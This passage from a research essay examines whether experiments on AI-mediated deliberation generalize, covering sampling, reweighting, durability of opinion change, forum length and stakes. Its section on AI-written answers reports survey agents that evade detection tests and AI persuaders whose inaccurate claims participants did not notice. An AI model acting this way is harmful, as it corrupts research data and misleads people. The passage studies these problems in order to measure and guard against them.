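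For each experiment, Coppock and colleagues estimated effects separately for up to 16 subgroups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party, which gave them 393 comparisons between an original and its repeat. The two samples never showed statistically significant effects in opposite directions. The two estimates differed significantly in 59 comparisons, or 15 percent. If the samples had been identical, about 5 percent would have differed significantly by chance, so some of the differences are probably real.

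Within a single experiment, a subgroup that had responded unusually strongly in the original usually didn't stand out on MTurk. Most subgroups responded about as much as the average participant, and the apparent exceptions were mostly noise. Coppock and colleagues concluded that people tend to respond alike to this kind of treatment, which is why a convenience sample gives roughly the right answer. (A later note, *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, corrects the amount of data behind this from 101,745 responses to 69,599 observations, without changing any estimate.)

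The researchers acknowledge that their evidence has limits. The subgroups were small and the categories crude, with everyone sorted into white or nonwhite. All the participants lived in the United States and took part online. More importantly, each repeat used the same text, questions and setting as its original. The comparison therefore shows what happens when researchers "run the same experiment on different people", but not whether the experiment resembles what they care about.

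### In a discussion, the other participants are part of the treatment

In a discussion, what people read depends on who else is in the group, so changing the sample also changes the treatment. The survey experiments repeated on MTurk did not have this problem, because everyone in a survey can read the same paragraph.

Results could depend heavily on the mix of opinions in a panel. If 90 percent of a panel is on one side of a question, a random group of three will contain both sides only 27 percent of the time. If the panel splits 60 to 40, the figure is 72 percent. A procedure that works only when people disagree could therefore look nearly useless in the first panel and quite effective in the second, even if people in both would respond identically to a given conversation.

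Tessler and colleagues provide the best available test of whether an AI-mediated procedure works beyond a convenience sample. They recruited participants for their main experiments through a crowdsourcing platform. For their virtual citizens' assembly, the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that helps run such assemblies, recruited 200 people. This sortition sample was drawn by lot and balanced to resemble the UK population by age, gender identity, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Its members endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced participants had, and group agreement again rose significantly.

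The assembly isn't a clean test of sampling, because it also met over three weeks and discussed its own questions. Tessler and colleagues' procedure still worked, and the simplest explanation is that the new participants, schedule and questions made little difference. But more engaging questions could have offset a weaker response from the new participants.

The balancing also covered only demographic traits, leaving out others that might matter more, such as trust in AI or willingness to change one's mind in front of strangers. An assembly can match the country on age and region and still include unusually many people who enjoy discussing politics.

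### Reweighting and its limits

Researchers can also adjust for a lopsided sample afterwards. Tessler and colleagues did this for their crowdsourced participants, using a method that counts people more heavily if their kind was underrepresented, and found similar results. The simplest version, reweighting, estimates the effect separately in each group and then averages the groups according to their share of the target population:

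effect in target = sum over groups of (effect in the group × group's share of the target)

Suppose a procedure raises agreement by 10 points among younger people and by 4 points among older people. Age is then an effect modifier, a trait that changes the size or direction of an effect. In a panel that is 70 percent younger people, the average effect is:

(10 × 0.70) + (4 × 0.30) = 8.2 points

In a population that is 45 percent younger people, it is:

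(10 × 0.45) + (4 × 0.55) = 6.7 points

The panel's estimate of the effect is 1.5 points too high, and reweighting removes the error. If the effect were 7 points in both age groups, the panel's average would be correct without reweighting, whatever its mix of ages. Coppock and colleagues' finding that people respond alike therefore helps researchers who rely on panels.

The calculation assumes that older people on the panel respond as older people elsewhere would. A 70-year-old who takes online surveys for money may be unlike most 70-year-olds in ways that affect how they respond to an AI mediator. Pauketat and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the assumption, because their samples differed in their views on AI even after adjustment for age and other traits.

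Researchers studying group discussion may also need to weight whole groups instead of individuals, because counting a conservative participant twice does not give the liberals in other groups a conservative to talk to. Li and colleagues estimate an effect on discussion quality of about 0.38 standard deviations in groups that disagreed and zero in groups that didn't. If these estimates are right, the average effect would be roughly 0.27 if 72 percent of groups in the target population contained both sides, but about 0.10 if only 27 percent did. The researchers would therefore need to know how the eventual procedure would assign people to groups, which nobody has decided.

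Reweighting fails when the sample contains no one from a group or no instance of a condition. A sample with few older people gives an imprecise estimate for them, which a larger sample can fix, but with no older people at all, reweighting has no estimate of the effect for them to use.

Data would also be missing if no session in an experiment had real consequences, but every session in the target helped decide how powerful AI behaves. The effect in the target would be 0.45 times the effect on younger people when stakes are high, plus 0.55 times the effect on older people when stakes are high. The experiment measured neither effect. Its 10 and 4 come from low-stakes sessions, so using them assumes that stakes make no difference.

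### People who would refuse

An assembly chosen by sortition includes only people who agreed to take part, because organizers can't make anyone attend. They usually send invitations to random addresses and then draw lots among the people who accept. If 4 percent accept, the assembly can match the country in every category the organizers balance, but all its members still come from that 4 percent.

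People who refuse to deliberate are therefore missing from both paid panels and sortition samples. Some are too busy or too ill. Others may object to the exercise, perhaps because they believe scripture has already settled the question or that the organizers will ignore them. Losing these people may not matter much in a discussion of the voting age, but leaving out everyone who rejects the premise is harder to justify in a procedure meant to represent humanity's values.

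Suppose 20 percent of the population would refuse, and the 6.7-point effect holds for the rest. If the refusers could somehow be persuaded to take part, the average effect would be:

(6.7 × 0.80) + (x × 0.20) = 5.4 + 0.2x

Here x is the effect on people who would normally refuse, which a study of volunteers can't measure. If x is between −10 and 10, the average effect is between about 3.4 and 7.4 points. Researchers could learn something about x by offering some reluctant people much higher pay, help with childcare or a shorter session, then comparing those who come only because of the offer with those who would have come anyway. This method would still leave out people whom no offer can persuade.

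The samples also leave out most of the world. The group experiments took place in the UK and the United States, and OpenAI's wider exercise involved no discussion. Tessler and colleagues expect their results to hold elsewhere, which is reasonable for a procedure in which people write privately and never confront one another. The same assumption would be riskier for live discussion, where customs about contradicting a stranger or an elder could affect who speaks.

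The evidence in favor of panels is of little use for judging whether results hold in other countries, because Coppock and colleagues compared American samples only with other American samples. Researchers could test this by running the Habermas Machine in several countries with the same questions, but they would have to check that it handles each language equally well. Otherwise, a weaker result in one country might reflect a poor translation.

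### When only the direction carries over

Sometimes researchers can say whether an effect would be positive or negative in the target population even when they can't estimate its size. In the example with refusers, the direction is fairly secure because the average effect would stay positive unless the procedure lowered agreement among refusers by more than 26.8 points.

Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, distinguish estimating the size of an effect ("effect-generalization") from predicting its direction ("sign-generalization"), and show that the second requires weaker assumptions. To generalize a sign, researchers deliberately vary the participants, treatments, outcomes or settings and test the direction of the effect in each variation. They must then argue that the variations cover a wide enough range to be informative about the target.

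To conclude that the effect is positive in every variation, researchers need convincing evidence from even the weakest one. The three main Habermas Machine experiments provide it. The smallest average gain in group agreement was 5.9 points, and a change at least that large would occur in only about two in a thousand experiments if the true change were zero. The assembly also produced a positive result, with people recruited in a different way.

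This is good evidence that AI mediation would also increase agreement in another group of British volunteers under similar conditions. It is weaker evidence about volunteers elsewhere, and weaker still about people with a reason to resist agreement. All four experiments used low stakes and about 15 minutes per question, so none of them shows whether the effect would go in the same direction if either changed.

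Knowing only the sign of an effect may also not be enough to guide a decision. Average gains of half a point and 20 points are both positive, but probably only the 20-point gain would justify asking millions of people for an hour of their time.

### Answers written by AI

Researchers have long worried about whether paid participants are attentive, and now they also have to ask whether participants wrote their own answers. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in *PNAS* that he had built an AI agent that could complete surveys convincingly. He concluded in the abstract, partly reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

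Westwood showed that an agent could do this, but not that many were doing it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he and others blur the differences between a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer, an agent that completes a survey someone has given it, and an agent that maintains a false identity on a platform for months. The last is much harder, they say, because platforms record each participant's behavior. One team member works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

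The best measurements so far come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave participants on seven platforms a survey with several tests for AI. As a check, they also gave it to 211 people in person, 2.4 percent of whom failed at least one of the five best tests. The failure rate on Prolific was 6 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate. It was 41 percent on MTurk and about 9 to 20 percent on the other five platforms. Some who failed may have been humans breaking the rules, for instance by pasting in text.

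Another 2026 study found lower rates, but MTurk was again the outlier. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, researchers flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, compared with around 16 percent of 400 from MTurk. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, and Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't check it. The participants had high approval ratings from earlier work, so less careful recruitment might produce worse results.

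The difference between platforms complicates the older case for panels. Coppock and colleagues did their repeats on MTurk before 2018, when its participants were real people often enough for effects to match. Someone repeating those experiments there today could get a different answer for reasons unrelated to external validity. (MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.)

AI-generated answers can shift a result. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk participants rated it much more ethical than people surveyed in person did. After the researchers removed responses that failed the tests, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

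Real participants who get help from a chatbot are probably a bigger problem for deliberation experiments than agents are. Zulkey reports that about a third of online survey takers said they had used tools such as ChatGPT to answer questions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* gives a similar figure for reported use in paid tasks with a lot of writing. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific by Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) in which 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may only have been moving their own words around, but many of the answers looked AI-generated. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use AI only to improve an answer.

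An AI-written answer can do more harm in a deliberation than in an ordinary survey, where it corrupts only one person's data, because everyone else in the group may respond to it or the mediator may build it into the statement they all read. If 6 percent of participants submit AI-written text, about 27 percent of groups of five will contain at least one such person. If a third of participants do, the figure is 87 percent.

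AI-written text could also make agreement look easier to reach than it is. Rilla and colleagues point out that language models tend to give less varied answers than people and to favor the views of rich Western countries. An AI mediator can easily reconcile five similar, reasonable paragraphs, even if the people who submitted them disagree sharply. Zulkey notes that AI-written answers can be "suspiciously nice", and a measure that rewards respectful messages, like the one Li and colleagues used, would count that niceness as better deliberation.

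Random assignment helps if participants use AI equally often in every condition, but they might not. Someone who has just spent seven minutes with a chatbot may copy its sentences from the screen into the group chat. Li and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had looked for information elsewhere, including from another AI system, but some may not have admitted it.

Suspecting that a group includes an AI system can also change how people behave, even when everyone in it is human. Rilla and colleagues suggest that participants with this suspicion may trust or disclose less. Li and colleagues told their participants that everyone in the group was human, but that assurance will become less convincing as people get used to meeting AI online.

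Researchers can reduce these problems by recruiting from platforms that verify identity, recording how people type, or holding discussions by voice or video, though each method has drawbacks. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid people for written answers reported seeing AI-generated ones, and more than half of those 44 had excluded them. Signs of AI use are unreliable, so exclusion can remove honest participants, as well as people who used AI to translate their views or write more fluently. In a survey, this means lost data, but a procedure meant to collect everyone's values could end up excluding the values of people who write poorly in the study's language.

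The risk of AI-generated answers would probably be greater in large-scale reflection to guide AI than in today's experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent whose designer knew their detection methods in advance, and it escaped detection every time. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so running it for the payment would lose money. But someone who wanted to influence the values of powerful AI systems might be willing to pay for it, and at that rate a million false participants would cost about $6 million. Verifying identities would make this much harder. In Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), Westwood argues that the technology to confirm real human participation already exists. However, it can only confirm that a person took part, and that person could still have asked a chatbot what to value.

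## Follow-up studies and longer forums: does more time change the result?

An hour-long experiment can't show whether a change of mind lasts, or whether people would have reached a different view if they had deliberated for longer. These questions are separate, since people could keep a view they reached in an hour for years, or soon abandon one they reached after a month of discussion. The Habermas Machine and reflective-chatbot experiments took no measurements after the session, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of study. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether changes last, but much less on whether longer deliberation leads to different views.

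### A weekend in Dallas and the following year

In September 2019, an event called America in One Room brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) tracked the opinions of these voters over the following year, and those of 844 controls who did not attend but answered nearly the same surveys.

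Participants received briefing materials that advisers with different political views had checked for balance. They then alternated between moderated groups of about 13 people and larger sessions where they could question experts. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants discussed each of the five issues in both kinds of session. They therefore spent roughly three hours on an issue, compared with 15 minutes on a question for the Habermas Machine's participants.

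Before and after the weekend, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 that divided the parties most, where at least 15 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale. By Sunday, the party averages had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Republicans moved by up to 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration proposals, as did Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans.

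To track these changes, the researchers averaged each person's ratings into a policy score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The last column below shows the share of the weekend's change that remained ten months later.

| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Change remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
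| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

Reversion, the return of opinions towards their starting point, was therefore substantial on most issues. Health care may be an exception, though the pandemic could have changed people's views on it by the follow-up in July 2020. When Fishkin and colleagues accounted for such outside influences by comparing participants with a control group over the same ten months, the lasting effects on policy views appeared to disappear. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a short summary from Stanford's CDDRL, conflicts with the article by describing the remaining differences as still significant compared with the control group.

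Other effects did last. Participants were more likely than controls to follow the 2020 election campaign and to think their own political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, a difference that was absent at the end of the weekend and appeared only by the following July. Participants had apparently kept learning after they went home.

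Just before the election, participants also preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, and controls by only 4. The weekend may not explain much of that gap, because the groups differed from the start. The controls' average policy score was initially 0.33 points more conservative than the participants', a bigger difference than the 0.27-point change the weekend produced in participants.

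Fishkin and colleagues tried to allow for this by using the controls to predict how people with given characteristics would vote. Participants with middling policy scores still chose Biden more often than predicted. In a separate analysis, the researchers attributed about 2 points of Biden's extra support to the shift in policy views over the weekend, or about 5 points among people in the middle. Those estimates assume that nothing unmeasured influenced both a person's shift and their vote.

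The lasting effects were mostly on how people engaged with politics, while their positions on particular policies returned to what they had been. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a much shorter study, reports that a reflective conversation with an AI system raised intellectual humility, roughly a person's readiness to admit they might be wrong. Among its 400 participants, this effect also lasted, and was as large after 14 days as it had been immediately after the conversation. Two weeks is a short time, but it's at least possible that deliberation changes habits of thought more durably than it changes conclusions.

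### Does reversion discredit the judgment?

Fishkin and colleagues argue that reversion does not undermine a forum's main purpose. A government that consults a random sample of the public wants to know what people think while the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. After that, "memories fade", and participants return to their usual friends and news sources. Jury trials lend this view some support, since courts do not reopen a verdict because jurors have later forgotten the testimony.

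This is a good reply for advice that someone will use soon, and Fishkin and colleagues make it about public consultation. A procedure whose output guided powerful AI for decades would need more than that, because it matters why people went back to their old views. At least four explanations fit the Dallas data:

- Participants forgot the arguments, and would reach Sunday's conclusions again if someone reminded them.
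- A year of one-sided campaign messages pulled them back.
- They kept thinking and found objections that nobody had raised at the hotel.
- They had never been fully persuaded, and had gone along with a dozen people they had come to like.

If participants forgot, Sunday's judgment is probably still the better guide to their values. If they had been going along with the group, or had since found good objections, July's judgment is the better guide. The control group shows that voters in general did not change in the same way, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

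Researchers could learn more by inviting participants back. Half of them could return after ten months, read the same briefing and discuss immigration with a new group. If their average score fell from 4.01 to near 3.17 again, the judgment they reached that weekend would at least be reproducible. The other half could reread the reasons they gave the first time. If that restored their view, forgetting would be the most likely explanation.

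Even if the judgment were reproducible, people would still be living under values that they endorsed for one weekend and mostly reject in everyday life. Countries do live under constitutions written in unusual moments, but they can usually amend them, and a government that consults the public can ask again the next year. If people revert to their earlier views, the case for acting on their considered judgments is therefore strongest when they can revisit the decision, and it weakens the longer the result is meant to bind.

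### Eight minutes with an AI, two months later

In one well-known case, the effects of a short chat did not vanish within days, even though opinions had moved back a long way after a whole weekend of deliberation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than among controls, who chatted with the AI about a neutral topic.

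The researchers contacted participants again after 10 days and after 2 months, and found no significant change from the ratings they gave right after the conversation. About 14 percent did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the estimated effect would still be 12.7 points.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested which part of the conversation was responsible by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 US adults. It made little difference whether participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, whether they thought of the exchange as a debate, or whether they read a single tailored message instead of having a conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using evidence or reasoned argument. The researchers measured belief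 immediately afterwards, so the results explain the initial drop better than its persistence. The drop may last because people remember why a supposed piece of evidence is wrong.

Changes in political attitudes have proved less durable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had AI models argue for an assigned position on British political issues in conversations that averaged nine minutes. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect on participants' attitudes remained.

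A later project followed people for longer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and champion debaters, on ten UK policy questions. AI moved attitudes by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the humans by 7.3. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), or 14 percent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen to 0.4 points and was no longer detectable. The follow-up was not preregistered, but people who had talked to AI and those who had talked to humans returned at similar rates.

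Taken together, the two projects suggest that the loss isn't steady. If attitudes kept 40 percent of a change each month, only about 0.01 percent would be left after ten months:

0.40¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

The observed 14 percent is far more than that. Probably most of the loss comes early and the small remainder fades slowly. (This calculation is only a rough guide because the issues, models and participants differed.) A follow-up after a week or a month may therefore be a poor predictor of the position after a year, let alone ten.

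Consider the Habermas Machine's average gain of about 8 points in group agreement. If the gain faded like the political attitudes in the 2026 study, about 1 point would remain after ten months:

8 × 0.14 ≈ 1.1 points

The effect might last better than that, because participants wrote their own opinions and critiques and nobody tried to push them towards an assigned position. It might also disappear, as the America in One Room effects seem to have done once the researchers took the controls into account. A ten-month follow-up would be cheap compared with the original experiments and would need no new software.

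Persistence should not count as proof of good reflection, though, because a person could hold on to a false belief for just as long as a true one. In the 2026 experiments, persuasion depended heavily on how many factual claims a persuader made, and less on how many were accurate. Participants were also very bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

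### Beliefs about facts and beliefs about values

A simple explanation for these results is that factual corrections last longer than changes in values. People who learn that a conspiracy theory is false keep most of what they learned for at least two months, whereas people who change their minds about immigration or public spending drift back toward their earlier views. If so, this would matter for proposals such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. In his example, Fred is mistaken about which box contains a diamond, and one sentence of information would permanently correct him. If most of the difference between people's present and reflective values came from errors like Fred's, short interventions might remove much of it.

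The evidence doesn't yet justify that conclusion. The conspiracy and policy experiments differed in several ways besides their subject:

- In the conspiracy experiments, the AI answered reasons that participants had given for a belief of their own choosing. In the political experiments, the researchers had assigned the position in advance.
- Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory may rarely hear it defended again. Arguments about taxes and immigration are in the news every day, and most of them are one-sided.
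- The longest conspiracy follow-up was at two months and the longest political one at about ten. Belief in the conspiracies might have crept back by then too.

Policy attitudes also depend on both factual and moral beliefs. Someone may oppose a minimum wage increase because they expect it to cost jobs, or because they think the state shouldn't interfere in private contracts. The AI persuaders in the 2026 study made about 37 factual claims per conversation, so they may have shifted attitudes mainly by changing what people expected a policy to do. If participants later forgot those claims, their attitudes would return to what they were without their values ever changing.

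A better test would compare a factual and a moral question about the same subject. For example, an AI could discuss with some participants whether the death penalty deters murder, and with others whether it would be wrong even if it did. Researchers could keep the conversations the same length, then ask everyone both questions after two months and again after ten. If only the changes in the factual answers lasted, that would be fairly strong evidence that moral conclusions are less durable. None of the studies above makes this comparison, and the conspiracy results in particular are weak evidence about how long a moral conclusion would last.

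### Do longer forums end up somewhere else?

When a change fades, it may be because people never had enough time to think it through. Organizers of citizens' assemblies often argue that participants need days to absorb information, question experts and come to trust each other. Testing this requires forums that differ in length but little else, which are hard to find.

Citizens' Initiative Reviews come fairly close to testing whether more time changes the result. Before a public vote on a proposal, 20 to 24 citizens study it, hear from advocates and experts, and write a statement for other voters. The first four reviews, in 2010 and 2012, lasted five days. The organizers then cut the process to three and a half days to save money. A comparison of fifteen reviews held between 2010 and 2018 covers 96 people who attended the longer version and 222 who attended the shorter one.

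Panelists in the five-day reviews moved by an average of 1.42 points on a five-point scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", compared with 1.12 in the four-day reviews. They were also more confident that they had learned enough to make an informed decision (4.83 out of 5, compared with 4.57), but they did not rate the quality of the deliberation significantly higher.

The relationship between the quality of deliberation and opinion change also depended on the length of the review. Each panelist rated how carefully the review had weighed arguments, evidence and values. A rating one point higher was associated with 0.32 points more opinion change in five-day reviews, but 0.19 points less in four-day reviews. The researchers suggest there may be a turning point between the fourth and fifth days, and that before it, rigorous discussion helps people learn quickly but makes them a little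 reluctant to change their opinions.

The idea is interesting, but it rests on only four longer reviews. All four came first, took place in Oregon, and had official status, which only three of the eleven shorter reviews had. The reviews also dealt with different proposals. Having 318 panelists helps less than it seems to, because more panelists at each review can't show how reviews differ. The gap was probably larger than it looks, because panelists at most reviews, including all four longer ones, reported their original opinion only afterwards, from memory, which tends to understate change. The exceptions were the 2014 reviews, which were all short.

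The comparison also records only how far people's views moved. Two panels could each shift by 1.4 points and reach opposite conclusions. To learn whether longer deliberation leads to different conclusions, researchers would need to give the same proposal to panels of different lengths and compare their verdicts.

Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, did give groups of different lengths the same question. They asked whether patients and doctors should be free to make any medical decision whatever the evidence shows, or whether society should sometimes set limits. Their trial involved 1,338 people in four parts of the United States. The researchers assigned participants at random, among the formats each person was willing to attend, to one of these:

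- two hours in person
- five hours by teleconference, spread over four weekly sessions
- six hours, mostly in two meetings a week apart
- twenty hours over two and a half days
- an hour of reading at home, with no discussion.

The hardest attitude to shift was whether evidence should take priority over the preferences of patients and doctors. Only the 20-hour panel moved it significantly more than reading did, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. The six-hour forum moved it by 0.10 points. Given standard errors of 0.09 and 0.06, the difference between the two forums could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that difficult value questions need about 20 hours.

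Other results did not increase consistently with forum length. Knowledge test scores rose most in the 20-hour panel, by 17.2 percentage points, but the two-hour session came second with 12.5, ahead of the five- and six-hour forums. The two-hour and six-hour groups shifted significantly more than readers did on whether medical research matters more than a doctor's knowledge of the patient, but the 20-hour panel did not.

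The formats also differed in much more than length. The 20-hour panels had 24 to 30 members, met seven experts and worked through five case studies, while the two-hour groups had 12 members, one case study and no experts. If the long panels did have a distinct effect, it may have come from the experts rather than the extra time. Carman and colleagues surveyed participants before and after the process but not months later, so the trial can't show whether 20 hours produced a more lasting change than two.

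None of these studies randomly assigns people to either hours or weeks of deliberation on the same question with everything else held constant. The Habermas Machine's virtual assembly lasted three weeks but took up new questions each week. In *Talk2AI* (2026), people discussed a single topic, such as climate change, with an AI system every week for four weeks. The researchers randomized which AI model each person talked to but gave everyone the same four-week schedule. Their data can show how opinions develop over a month of conversations, but not how the same people's opinions would have developed with only one conversation.

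A clean experiment might assign groups to two hours in one evening, eight hours over a weekend or eight hours over two months, with identical materials and group sizes. Comparing the two eight-hour versions would show whether it helps to sleep on a question and talk about it at home. Everyone would answer the final survey on the same date, several months later. Researchers would need to track attendance. In Carman and colleagues' trial, about 75 percent of people assigned to the two-hour session took part, but only 68 percent did so in each of the formats spread over more than a week. More people would probably drop out over two months, and a difference between the groups might then come from who stayed.

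### A career's worth of reflection

Studying professional philosophers is a rough substitute for an experiment nobody can run, in which people would think about moral questions for years. Philosophers have already done this, often with the same questions that researchers use in experiments. If long reflection makes moral judgment more stable, philosophers should be less swayed than other people by irrelevant details such as the order of the questions.

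In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral scenarios affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. They gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of scenarios in different orders. In one familiar pair, people judge whether it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether it is acceptable to push someone into its path to save the five. People who consider the pushing case first are more likely to judge the two actions alike. The order also affected which general principles philosophers went on to endorse, including the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm as a side effect from harm as a means. Philosophers seem to have adjusted their principles to fit judgments that depended partly on the order of the questions.

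In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the effect of reflection by making some participants pause before answering and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect of order, nor did it reduce framing effects, where people choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost. Even philosophers who said they had expertise on the issue, or had a stable opinion about it beforehand, were just as susceptible.

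A short pause allows little reflection, and people aren't randomly assigned to become philosophers. The considerations on each side of these scenarios may also be nearly balanced, so a small influence can change the answer. Most people's opposition to slavery, by contrast, presumably doesn't depend on what they read a minute earlier. The philosophers answered alone, whereas in a discussion, someone who saw the pushing case first might meet someone who saw the other case first, and both might notice that the order had influenced their answers.

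Still, the results count against assuming that more thought will remove arbitrary influences on its own. A large reflection procedure would have to ask its questions in some order, and early answers could influence the principles people use to answer later ones. With more time, participants might become more confident in those principles while still being just as influenced by which questions came first. Designers could check for this by giving randomly chosen groups the same questions in different orders and seeing whether their conclusions converge. Researchers could add the same check to an hour-long experiment now, then see whether the effect of order shrinks in longer ones.

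## Experiments and forums that vary the stakes

The philosophers were judging hypothetical trolley cases, and no law changed because five strangers endorsed a statement about the voting age. If something had depended on their answers, these people might have thought harder, but they might also have been less honest. "Stakes" can mean at least three things here, and people often use evidence about one to make claims about another.

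Payment for performance, such as a bonus for each correct answer, mainly makes participants more attentive. A personal stake in the outcome also affects how they argue. A driver discussing a new road toll has a reason to read the briefing closely, but also to overstate how much the toll would hurt and to concede nothing. Consequences for other people could make participants more careful, but also more stubborn, because someone who believes a policy would hurt children may feel justified in exaggerating and think it wrong to compromise.

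A procedure that guided powerful AI would give everyone a personal stake and have enormous consequences for others, so any bonus would be trivial in comparison. But bonuses are much easier to study, and researchers have studied them extensively.

### Paying people to think harder

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for doing well. Most often, more money made no difference to average performance, though it tended to make results less scattered. Higher pay helped with tasks where effort improves performance, such as memorizing. In one study, people who earned ten cents for each item they recalled from an accounting checklist remembered 12.0 of 28 items, compared with 9.8 for people paid a flat fee.

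Extra effort can also backfire. In another study, participants predicted which students had won honors, with the help of a formula that was right 70 percent of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66 percent right. Those playing for money tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63 percent right.

The sums in these studies were mostly small. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered 1,236 students in Nairobi a bonus of either $1.30 or $130, which was more than a typical month's income for them. The students worked on problems that people usually get wrong. For example, 1 percent of women at a screening have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80 percent of those who have it and 9.6 percent of those who don't. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is:

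(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8 percent

Most people guess far too high, because they neglect how rare the disease is.

With $130 available, students took about 40 percent longer to answer, so they were evidently trying. But in five of the six types of task, they made about as many errors as the students offered $1.30. In the sixth, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, they improved by about 0.2 standard deviations. Even with the large bonus, error rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent. Enke and colleagues had also asked 68 researchers and economics students to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected raising pay from standard to very high to improve performance by 25 percent.

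This result is mildly reassuring about deliberation experiments, which usually pay participants for their time. If participants reason badly, low pay probably isn't the main cause. The result also gives little reason to hope that high stakes would remove the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in philosophers. But Enke and colleagues' students worked alone, whereas in a group, one member who spots a mistake can explain it to the rest. Their problems also had known answers, while on a moral question nobody knows which answer should earn the bonus.

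Flat pay may still affect what participants care about. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI, and found that 41 mentioned only a base payment. They warn that money can become participants' main motive, rather than the importance of the decision they are asked to make.

Camerer and Hogarth's review includes one experiment on groups with a personal stake in the outcome. In 1978, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott had five-person committees choose a point on a two-dimensional map of policies, and paid each member more the closer the choice was to that member's best point. Raising the rate from a few cents to a few dollars per unit of distance barely changed how far committees landed, on average, from the outcome game theory predicts, but it made the results much more consistent. However, the payments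 defined what each member wanted, so nobody had any values to reconsider.

The review's most relevant results for questions about values come from tasks with no right answer. People dividing a sum between themselves and a stranger usually kept substantially more when the money was real. In one study, 31 percent of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, and 9 percent actually did. Camerer and Hogarth attribute this to people presenting themselves as they would like to be seen when nothing is at stake.

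### Real and imagined moral choices

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 participants £20 and told them that another person was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 per shock to weaken or cancel it, and keep whatever was left, multiplied by up to ten. They thought they were watching the shocks live, but the video was a recording. Participants kept £12.52 on average.

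Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said what they would do. They kept £1.53 of imaginary money. In a separate survey, 74 percent of 88 people had predicted the reverse, that participants would be less selfish when the choice was real.

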